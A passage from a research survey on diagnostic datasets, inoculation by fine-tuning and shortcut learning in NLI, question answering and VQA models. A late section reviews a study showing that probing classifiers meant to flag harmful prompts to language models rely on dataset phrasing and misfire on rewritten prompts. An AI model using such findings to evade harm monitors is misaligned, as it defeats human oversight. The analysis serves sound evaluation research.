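| Adversarial SQuAD | over 60% (BiDAF, 400 examples) | falls by about 7% |

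Fine-tuning on 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data, was enough for ESIM to handle the word-overlap and negation tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the original failures to a blind spot in the training data, but Rozen and colleagues challenged this interpretation later in 2019.

An experiment by Naik and colleagues also suggests caution. They retrained the BiLSTM on MultiNLI plus a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on ordinary examples. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", it scored only 49.0%. The model had learned to ignore that phrase, but not irrelevant phrases in general. This experiment used far more examples than inoculation does, but an inoculated model could close the gap in the same way.

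The evidence for a fundamental weakness is stronger for spelling errors than for length mismatch. A version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter did no better after inoculation, so the problem isn't just that ESIM treats a misspelled word as an unknown one. On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5% below its original score, which left little to recover. In both cases, a model that learns nothing from 1,000 examples might still learn from 100,000.

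In Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes last. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably exploited this, as Jia and Liang had found that models retrained on such passages did. Ignoring the last sentence would help on the edited passages but hurt on ordinary ones, where that sentence may contain the answer.

### Success on numerical reasoning without arithmetic

It would be surprising if 100 examples had taught ESIM to reason about quantities. Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation and found that three rules, none of which looks at a number, correctly label 82% of the 7,596 examples:

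| Rule, applied in this order | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 0 |
| If the premise contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,532 | 132 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 2,466 | 1,231 |

The rules work because of how Naik and colleagues built the test. To make an entailed pair, they took a sentence such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and wrote a hypothesis saying that he has less than 750 pounds. To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences, which moved "less than" into the premise. (Liu and colleagues say that the phrase is in the hypothesis of the neutral pairs, but their counts fit Naik and colleagues' method only if it is in the premise.)

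These patterns could also explain why the original scores fell. Naik and colleagues suggest that crowd workers often used "more than" and "less than" to write contradictions for MultiNLI, whereas hypotheses with either phrase are usually entailed in the numerical test. A model that learns the numerical test's pattern will make mistakes on MultiNLI. But few MultiNLI sentences are likely to contain these phrases, so the model must have learned other patterns too.

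Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work well when most of the diagnostic examples have the same label. Every example in the antonymy test is labelled "contradiction", so a model can get a perfect score by always giving that answer. Its accuracy on MultiNLI would then fall to about a third, which would look like a conflict between the two datasets but wouldn't show whether the model understands antonyms. Liu and colleagues therefore left the test out of their main analysis.

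### The outcome depends on the model and its settings

For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step, and reported the best diagnostic score. This choice can affect the outcome. Suppose one rate produced the scores in the worked example, 79% on the original set and 77% on the diagnostic set, and another produced 65% and 80%. Choosing the best diagnostic score would select the second rate and suggest a conflict between the datasets, even though the same model could close 90% of the gap and lose only one point on the original set with the first rate.

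Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, introduced "lossless inoculation", which selects the settings with the highest average of the two scores:

$$M^* = \underset{M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{S_{\text{orig}}(M) + S_{\text{diag}}(M)}{2}$$

In the worked example, the averages are 78% and 72.5%, so this method would choose the model that kept its original skill.

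They tested it on eight sets of examples generated from formal rules. Six cover basic logic, including counting and comparisons of height. The other two cover monotonicity, which concerns the effect of replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. For example, "all dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced". They fine-tuned the models on 50 to 3,000 examples from each set.

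| Model | Logic after inoculation (%) | Monotonicity after inoculation (%) | Change on MultiNLI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | −5.9 |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7 | 93.5 | −6.7 |

Before inoculation, BERT scored 47.3% on the logic sets and 62.8% on the monotonicity sets. Decomposable attention never mastered the comparisons of height. Richardson and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because it isn't sensitive to word order. "John is taller than Erik" and "Erik is taller than John" contain the same words, so more examples are unlikely to help. Both the model's design and its scores support the diagnosis of a weakness in the model.

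*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) shows the effect of the model even more clearly. It introduces MoNLI, a set of 2,678 examples that tests how "not" reverses an inference. For example, if three children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was treating nearly all of them as if "not" were absent.

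SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, which suggests a gap in the data. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. The models apparently needed examples in which the correct answer depended on the effect of "not".

Geiger and colleagues then inoculated four models with negated examples, choosing each model's settings by the average of its two scores. None of the words they swapped in the test examples were swapped in the fine-tuning examples, so the models couldn't succeed by memorizing word pairs.

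| Model | SNLI before (%) | SNLI after (%) | Negated examples before (%) | Negated examples after (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 130 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 127 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 117 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 99 |

BERT closed the smallest share of its gap but was the only model to keep its score on SNLI. By Liu and colleagues' interpretation, BERT's result would indicate a blind spot in the data, and ESIM's would indicate a conflict between the two datasets. Yet both models used the same datasets, and BERT's scores show that one model can do well on both. A fall in the original score may therefore mean only that a model forgets easily.

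### Inoculation on tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, inoculated RoBERTa-Large on InfoTabS, an NLI dataset in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. In one experiment they edited the hypotheses, for example by changing the length of an album from 46 to 56 minutes. Fine-tuning on 100 edited examples raised the model's accuracy on edits that changed the correct label from 51.5% to 57.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the standard test set from 74.9% to 67.4%. Using 200 or 300 examples made little further difference.

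They conclude that the original and edited data conflict, probably because the model relies on artifacts that don't work for the edited examples. Judging from their own figures, though, accuracy probably fell because the model had learned to avoid the answer "neutral", a less obvious version of the problem with skewed labels. They edited no neutral hypotheses, so the fine-tuning examples had only two of the three labels. On a sample of original pairs with those two labels, accuracy hardly changed (68.9% before fine-tuning and 68.1% after). About a third of the test pairs are neutral, so accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 20 points to produce the overall drop.

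This doesn't explain their other experiment, in which they edited facts in the tables. Fine-tuning on 100 of those examples lowered accuracy on the original non-neutral pairs from 72.0% to 66.1%.

A later study of the same dataset shows that one model's results can vary widely with the type of edit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 500 examples of each of five types of edit, first separately and then mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

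| Fine-tuned on | Original test | Character edits | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Character edits | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
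| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
| All five, mixed | 72.6 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Training on examples with edited locations improved accuracy on examples with edited numbers by 17 points, although the two require different knowledge. The sets may share a label pattern, since the paper's sample edits of both types turn an entailment into a contradiction. If most examples in both sets are contradictions, a model could improve on both by predicting contradiction more often.

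The mixed training kept most of the gains on numbers and locations without lowering the original score, although the model lost about 3 points on a separate test with unfamiliar topics. Much of the damage from training on numbers or locations alone therefore seems to come from using only one type of example, not from a conflict that no model could resolve.

### Examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning

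Fine-tuning a large language model is expensive, and outsiders often can't do it, so Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also tried describing an edit in the prompt and including some worked examples of it. They tested GPT-3.5 on 300 examples of each type of edit and reported large gains on some types, such as from 51.0% to 67.6% on character edits.

That comparison is with a prompt that contained no examples. They also tested a prompt with worked examples from the original dataset, which is a better baseline.

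| Type of edit | No examples (%) | Ordinary examples (%) | Edited examples and a description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 51.0 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Negation | 53.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| Numbers | 62.7 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| Locations | 61.0 | 61.0 | 59.3 |
| Paraphrases | 60.3 | 68.0 | 67.3 |
| Average | 57.6 | 64.2 | 64.0 |

On average, ordinary examples helped as much as edited ones. With 300 test examples, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so even the 4.6-point difference on character edits could be due to chance. LLaMA-2-70B averaged 62.7% with ordinary examples and 60.7% with edited ones. For GPT-3.5, the prompt about character edits worked better on edited locations (69.0%) than the prompt written for locations (59.3%). Most of the improvement seems to come from seeing how to do the task, or from a general warning about altered text, rather than from learning about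 a particular edit.

Prompting with examples is also a weaker test of what a model can learn than fine-tuning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so if the model doesn't improve, it may just have made poor use of the examples.

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls in open models, from Llama-2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4, when the examples in a prompt contain edits that leave the task unchanged. It compares the results with those from prompts with no examples and prompts with unedited examples, to separate the effect of the edits from the benefit of having examples at all.

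Huang and colleagues found that putting original mathematics problems in the prompt caused new errors on the hard edits, and that these errors were more common in large models than in small ones. They regard examples in a prompt as a form of training and suspect that simple fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would also make models worse at recognizing when a familiar method no longer applies.

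## When does fine-tuning teach the set and not the skill?

Fine-tuning on part of a diagnostic set can raise a model's score on the rest without teaching it the skill the set tests. Holding items out only ensures that the model hasn't seen those exact items. The training and test items may still share a template, an editing rule or an artifact, and the model can raise its score by learning whatever they share. This matters for inoculation, where researchers conclude from the higher score that the model has learned the skill.

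Suppose that $P$ is the distribution of items that the builders' method produces, $f$ is a rule that uses the skill and is always right, and $g$ is a shortcut. The shortcut's accuracy on held-out items is

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\left[g(x) = f(x)\right].$$

If $f$ and $g$ agree on nearly every held-out item, even a huge held-out sample can't show which one a model has learned. In the numerical reasoning test, the three rules that didn't use the numbers gave the correct answer on 82% of items. A model's score there is therefore little evidence of the skill unless it exceeds 82%, and even a higher score could come from a better shortcut. To tell the skill from the shortcut, researchers need items that require the same skill but come from a different source, where $f$ and $g$ often disagree.

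### Changing the sentences, verbs and numbers

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, built such items for two kinds of inference. The first is dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which mean the same thing. The second is numerical inference, where the items depend on "more than" and "less than". For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years.

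They made the items from templates, in four steps:

1. They picked suitable premises from MultiNLI's training data and replaced at least four parts of each with blanks, leaving the words that mattered for the inference. One template was "[who] [will or won't] lend [whom] [what]".
2. Crowd workers wrote six fillers for each blank. Combining these gave hundreds of premises per template, such as "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land."
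3. A program wrote the hypotheses. For a dative premise, it made two entailed hypotheses (the allies will lend some of their land to Italy, or just lend some of their land) and one contradiction (they will lend Italy). For a numerical premise, it made 22 hypotheses by changing the number and the phrase before it.
4. They sorted the templates into simple, medium and complex, according to the length of the sentence and how deeply the key word was embedded in its grammatical structure.

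There were 91,000 dative examples, generated from 28 templates, and 602,000 numerical examples, generated from 30. The model was the base version of BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where it scored 84.7%. Before any further training, it got 99.9% of the dative entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. Since the premise and hypothesis shared nearly all their words, it almost always answered "entailment". On the numerical examples it scored 39.8% overall and only 1.7% on the neutral ones.

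Rozen and colleagues then inoculated the model. They never used the same template for both fine-tuning and testing, which is stricter than only holding out items. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose from about 0 to 90%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2%. The model needed about 10,000 numerical examples to do well and was nearly perfect after 100,000, though its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5%. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that MultiNLI had a blind spot for both kinds of inference and that BERT could learn both.

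Next, they changed one feature at a time between fine-tuning and testing.

| Inference | What changed | Same templates in both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | complexity of the sentence | no | training on simple sentences worked less well for complex ones |
| Dative | the main verb | yes | accuracy stayed about the same |
| Numerical | complexity of the sentence | no | a gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
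| Numerical | range of the numbers | yes | under 70% on new ranges, even after 20,000 examples |

In the last test, the model was fine-tuned on numbers from 30 to 49. It did much better on that range than on 60–79 or 200–299, where it seemed to have stopped improving. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much the same as for 200–299. The test sentences used the same templates as the training sentences, with only the fillers and numbers changed, so unfamiliar sentence structure can't explain the failure.

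This contradicts the diagnosis from inoculation alone. The earlier test drew both its fine-tuning and test numbers from 2 to 999, so it couldn't reveal that the model depended on having seen those numbers. Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness here, and suggest that it mostly memorized which number in each pair was larger. Memorization is plausible for the narrow range, because twenty numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, and each would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

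Memorizing pairs is less likely to explain the near-perfect score on the wide range. The numbers from 2 to 999 form almost a million ordered pairs, and 100,000 examples could include at most about a tenth of them. Unless the numbers were drawn very unevenly, most of the test pairs must have been new. The model may instead have learned roughly how large each number is from the comparisons it saw. This would help it with new pairs of familiar numbers, but it isn't a general rule for comparing numbers, so it wouldn't help with unfamiliar ones.

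The success on dative alternation also needs a caveat, because the contradictory hypotheses, in which someone lends Italy or bakes him, are odd even without the premise. A model could spot many of them by learning which things people usually lend or bake. Changing the verb or the sentence's complexity wouldn't expose this shortcut, because every version of the test builds its contradictions in the same way. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone would be a useful check.

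### Moving the distracting sentence

Jia and Liang ran a similar test on Adversarial SQuAD in 2017. They used a program to write a distracting sentence for every SQuAD training example, skipping the step where crowd workers fixed the grammar. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples.

A modified test set, AddSentMod, differs from AddSent in two ways. It puts the distracting sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, and it takes the fake answers from a different list. For example, AddSentMod uses "Charles Babbage" as a fake person's name where AddSent uses "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to a reader who understands the passage.

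| Test set | F1, original training | F1, with distracting sentences in training | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 | – |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 87 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 12 |

The last column uses the same formula as inoculation. The retrained model did almost as badly as the old one on AddSentMod, even though its results on AddSent alone look ideal, with the gap nearly closed and the original score hardly changed. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

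Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes and tried to fix the problem. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data that was one-fifth adversarial. In one version of the data, the distracting sentences followed AddSent's rules. In the other, called AddSentDiverse, they inserted each distracting sentence at a random place and used a random SQuAD answer of the right type as its fake answer. The table gives F1 scores.

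| Trained on | Original SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor in a random place | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractor sentence mattered most. Moving it to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. A model trained with the distractor always at the start scored 79.8 when it came first and 60.2 when it came last. Random placement during training made both positional shortcuts useless, and the resulting model scored less than 3 points below the AddSent-trained model on AddSent itself.

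The model trained on varied data has learned something more general, but all the tests still create distracting sentences the same way, by copying the question, swapping some words, and placing the result in a passage where it doesn't belong. A model could do well by rejecting sentences that don't fit their surroundings, without checking whether they answer the question. To rule this out, researchers could use distracting sentences that fit the passage, such as true statements about a related person or event.

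### Choosing the most informative examples

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tried to improve inoculation on Adversarial SQuAD by choosing the examples more carefully. They trained ELECTRA-Small on the adversarial set for five passes and recorded its F1 on every example after each pass. They called the examples whose scores varied most "ambiguous" and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the 500 most ambiguous ones. For comparison, they inoculated other copies with 700 random examples or 700 examples that contained a distracting sentence.

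The researchers shuffled the sentences in each adversarial passage to check whether the models had only learned to ignore the last sentence. They also tested the models on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Fine-tuned on | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
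| 700 with a distracting sentence | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

With the ambiguous examples, the model gained 12.4 points on Adversarial SQuAD but only 7.0 on the shuffled version. With random examples, the gains were 10.3 and 4.9. About half the improvement therefore seems to depend on the distracting sentence's position. Shuffling also makes ordinary passages harder to follow, but that can't explain much of the difference, since the original model lost only 2 points from shuffling.

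Chen and Tanrikulu take the gains on the shuffled passages as a sign that their method generalizes. The evidence is weak because they describe no separate test portion of the adversarial set. They chose the 500 training examples from a set of 1,787 and report results for the full set, so the model had apparently trained on more than a quarter of its test questions. The shuffled version contains the same questions and answers. They also cite better results on difficult "why" questions, but the model only went from 11 right to 14 out of 34.

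TriviaQA is the only test in the table that shares no questions with SQuAD, and all three inoculated models did worse on it than the original model did.

### When researchers know how the split was made

Researchers who know how a test was built can design a method to fit it, even if the model never trains on the test's items. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) documented a clear case with VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images.

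VQA-CP is an adversarial split of VQA v2, an older dataset in which a model can often guess the answer without using the image. For example, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a..." is usually "yes". VQA-CP sorts the questions into 65 types by their first few words, groups the questions of each type that have the same answer, and assigns each group at random to training or test. An answer that is common for a question type in training is therefore usually rare for that type in the test, so a model that relies on the common training answer will fail.

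This also gives away the test's answer frequencies, which are roughly the reverse of those in training. Teney and colleagues used this to make a method that ignores the image entirely. For each type of question, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of times the answer occurs in training}}.$$

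Suppose 90% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" in training and 10% are "yes" in the test set. The method will answer "no" to 90% of these test questions and be right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

They also ruled out a standard trained model's top-scoring answer to every question. They held out 8,000 questions from the training data to see how these tricks affect questions that follow the training pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent.

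| Method | Yes/no questions, test | Number questions, test | Other questions, test | Yes/no questions, held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 79.5 |
| Standard model, favourite answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 44.1 |
| Random answers, reversed frequencies | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.02 | 55.4 |
| Best published result they list for each type | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | – |

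Random answers beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. They are almost never right on the other questions, which have too many possible answers. When its top answer is ruled out, the standard model does well on yes/no questions for the same bad reason, but its accuracy on questions held out from the training set drops by 35 points.

Teney and colleagues found that nearly all the published methods exploited how the split was made, though most did so less openly than by reversing the answer frequencies. Some used the question's first words directly. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all of them chose their settings on the test set, which favors any setting that happens to push answers away from the training pattern.

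Researchers also commonly checked that a method still worked on ordinary questions by retraining it on VQA v2, which hid the loss in accuracy. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that reverses frequencies has little to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed this with their own method, which discourages a model from answering correctly when it sees the wrong image. With the setting that gave the best test score, the method reached 55.4% on the VQA-CP test, above the best published result of 52.0%. On the held-out training questions, it scored 54.2%, 10.5 points below the standard model. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points.

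They describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a milder setting, their own method raised accuracy on the "other" questions by 2 points and lowered it by about 2 points on similar held-out questions. They think the improvement may be a real gain in generalization, and they don't conclude that all the published methods were worthless.

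### Does adversarial training data help elsewhere?

Datasets that people write to fool a model are larger and more varied than sets built from templates, so training on them might teach more. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning crowd workers to write questions to fool BERT-Large, questions to fool ELECTRA-Large, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and received the same basic pay. Workers in the two adversarial groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

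Earlier comparisons often used datasets that differed in their passages, workers or instructions. With random assignment, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the attempt to fool a model.

The researchers took every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second contained the same number of questions per passage, picked at random from everything the adversarial workers had written. The third contained the same number of ordinary questions per passage. The researchers built three more sets in the same way from the questions that had fooled ELECTRA, then fine-tuned each of three models ten times on every set.

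The table shows RoBERTa-Large's results with the three BERT-based sets. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions where the model's answer was identical to the correct one.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the adversarial workers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
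| AdversarialQA, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training helped on the adversarial tests, including those written against other models, so the benefit wasn't limited to BERT's quirks. On most other tests, it did worse than ordinary training. Kaushik and colleagues tested the models on 12 other datasets, and BERT did significantly better on nine of them when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six. The main exception was DROP, whose builders had also asked people to write questions that fooled a model.

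The middle column helps explain this. The random questions came from workers who were trying to fool BERT, but many didn't fool it. This mix was better training data than the successful questions alone on nine of the ten tests in the table, so keeping only the model's errors made the data worse.

One reason may be that the questions that fooled BERT are less varied. In development sets of 1,130 questions, 587 of them started with "what", compared with 416 of the ordinary questions, and only 50 started with "when", compared with 148. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. A model trained on these questions gets little practice with dates. Trying to fool BERT also seems to have produced more questions involving numbers, which would help on DROP, although Kaushik and colleagues based this finding on samples of only 100 questions.

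### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens after many rounds. To make this feasible, they limited NLI to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed.

"Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit" compared three ways of collecting natural language inference data over 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote hypotheses with no model involved. A second group tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa-Large model, and a third tried to fool one that was retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 per round, and other workers checked the labels.

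To make the test set fair to all three methods, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs without consulting a model. They removed 21 examples because too many crowd workers disagreed with the label. On the remaining 979, individual workers were right 93.2% of the time.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which would mean, for example, an error rate of about 15% instead of 20%. The model trained on data from the fixed adversary fell in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. The adversarial groups had slightly fewer usable examples (6,911 and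 7,102, compared with 7,684), so the amount of data can't explain their advantage.

This is better evidence of a general skill than a gain on another adversarial set, because no model's errors determined what went into the test. But the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would do better on a new paragraph. Wallace and colleagues also trained the same kind of model as the adversary, and a different model might benefit less.

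### Label-changing edits as training data

Contrast sets are good at exposing shortcuts, so training on similar edits might teach a model not to use them. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers make small edits to SNLI examples to change their labels, a method known as counterfactual augmentation. According to *PairCFR* (2024), each of the 2,266 original examples has four edited versions, because workers produced each of the other two labels once by editing the premise and once by editing the hypothesis.

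In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three training sets and tested each model on MultiNLI, which covers more genres than SNLI. The first set had 1,666 original SNLI examples and their edited versions, about 8,300 in total. The second had 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the third had only the 1,666 originals.

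Huang, Liu and Bowman found that adding the edits to the originals helped, but adding ordinary examples helped just as much. The edits made no difference on most of the diagnostic sets they tried. On the negation stress test, the model trained with edits did worse than both other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. They suspect that the edits strengthened an artifact in the originals. For example, if workers often inserted "not" to create a contradiction, the model would see even more contradictions containing negation.

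They also measured variety by counting the distinct four-word sequences in each training set. The ordinary set had 60,200, the edited set 42,500 and the originals alone 21,500. Five versions of one scene use fewer different words than five separate scenes, so a small edit adds less new language than a new example.

Such edits could still be useful for training. If an edit took workers much less time than a new example, researchers could collect more of them, but Huang, Liu and Bowman assume that the two take about the same time. The edits came from crowd workers with general instructions, and experts who targeted particular artifacts might do better. Joshi and He examined the mixed record of this kind of data in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021).

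### What reconciles these results

Differences in the number of rounds of data collection explain part of the apparent disagreement among experiments on adversarial data. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and models trained on that data did worse on most outside tests than models trained on ordinary data. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, adversarial data also did worse in the early rounds and overtook ordinary data only in later ones.

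The number of examples written for each passage probably matters too. Kaushik and colleagues' training set had 11,330 questions about 3,412 passages, or about three per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had almost 700 hypotheses per paragraph. With only three questions per passage, workers can stick to the easiest way of fooling the model. After hundreds, the obvious tricks have run out or the model has learned to resist them, so workers have to try something else. Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial data had more varied wording and grammar and fewer artifacts than the ordinary data, which suggests that the workers didn't keep repeating one trick.

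The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues used 12 datasets with other passages and question styles, while Wallace and colleagues used the same ten paragraphs. These two studies don't show whether 20 rounds over thousands of passages would improve results on new ones.

Variety in the training data also explains many of the results from edited data. A model trained with distracting sentences in one position failed when they were moved, but a model trained with them in random positions didn't. BERT handled numbers within the range it had trained on and failed outside it. The label-changing edits added little variety and worked no better than new examples.

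However, variety in the fine-tuning data isn't always necessary. Rozen and colleagues' BERT model handled dative verbs absent from its fine-tuning examples. It had probably learned in pretraining that verbs such as "lend" and "give" behave alike, so it could apply what it learned about one to the other. It apparently had no equally useful knowledge of how numbers compare. Researchers can't assume which differences from the fine-tuning data a model will handle, so they have to test each one.

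### Classifiers that recognize the dataset

A recent example comes from AI safety, where one proposed way to detect harmful requests to a language model is to train a probing classifier on the model's internal representations of malicious and harmless prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested such classifiers on several open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

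Each classifier was trained on one dataset of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts, with 20% of the data held out for testing. This is the usual procedure, and the classifiers were almost always right. But because each type of prompt came from a single dataset, a classifier could succeed by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

To test this, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these rewritten prompts is "harmless". The table shows the range of accuracy across three models, four malicious datasets and two harmless ones. The rewritten prompts come from only two malicious datasets.

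| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the original datasets | malicious or harmless | 98.6–100 |
| Cleaned prompts | harmless | 8.0–37.0 |
| Cleaned prompts, rewritten in a different style | harmless | 82.7–100 |

The classifiers labelled 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. GPT-4o may have left a few of them harmful, but not nearly enough to explain these rates. When GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the classifiers labelled most of them as harmless, which suggests that the phrasing had caused the malicious labels.

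The classifiers may have recovered on the rewritten prompts by treating most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, rather than by judging each one correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on one malicious dataset and tested them on two others, the classifiers detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts from an unfamiliar harmless dataset. A classifier that treated most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would produce both results, as well as the high score on the rewritten prompts.

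Individual words also misled the classifiers, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A simple word-counting method that used no internal representations scored 84% to 100% on the original held-out prompts, so the classifiers could have scored highly there from surface wording alone.

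The language models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of the malicious prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones, on datasets they had not been trained to classify. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. The comparison would be stronger if it included the cleaned prompts, since the word-counting results show that the malicious and harmless prompts in the original datasets are easy to tell apart without understanding them.

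## How should a diagnostic result be checked and reported?

Researchers often report a diagnostic score from a single training run. Training the same model again could change that score by tens of points, even if its score on ordinary test data hardly moved. Researchers should therefore first check how much the diagnostic score varies across training runs.

### Variation between training runs

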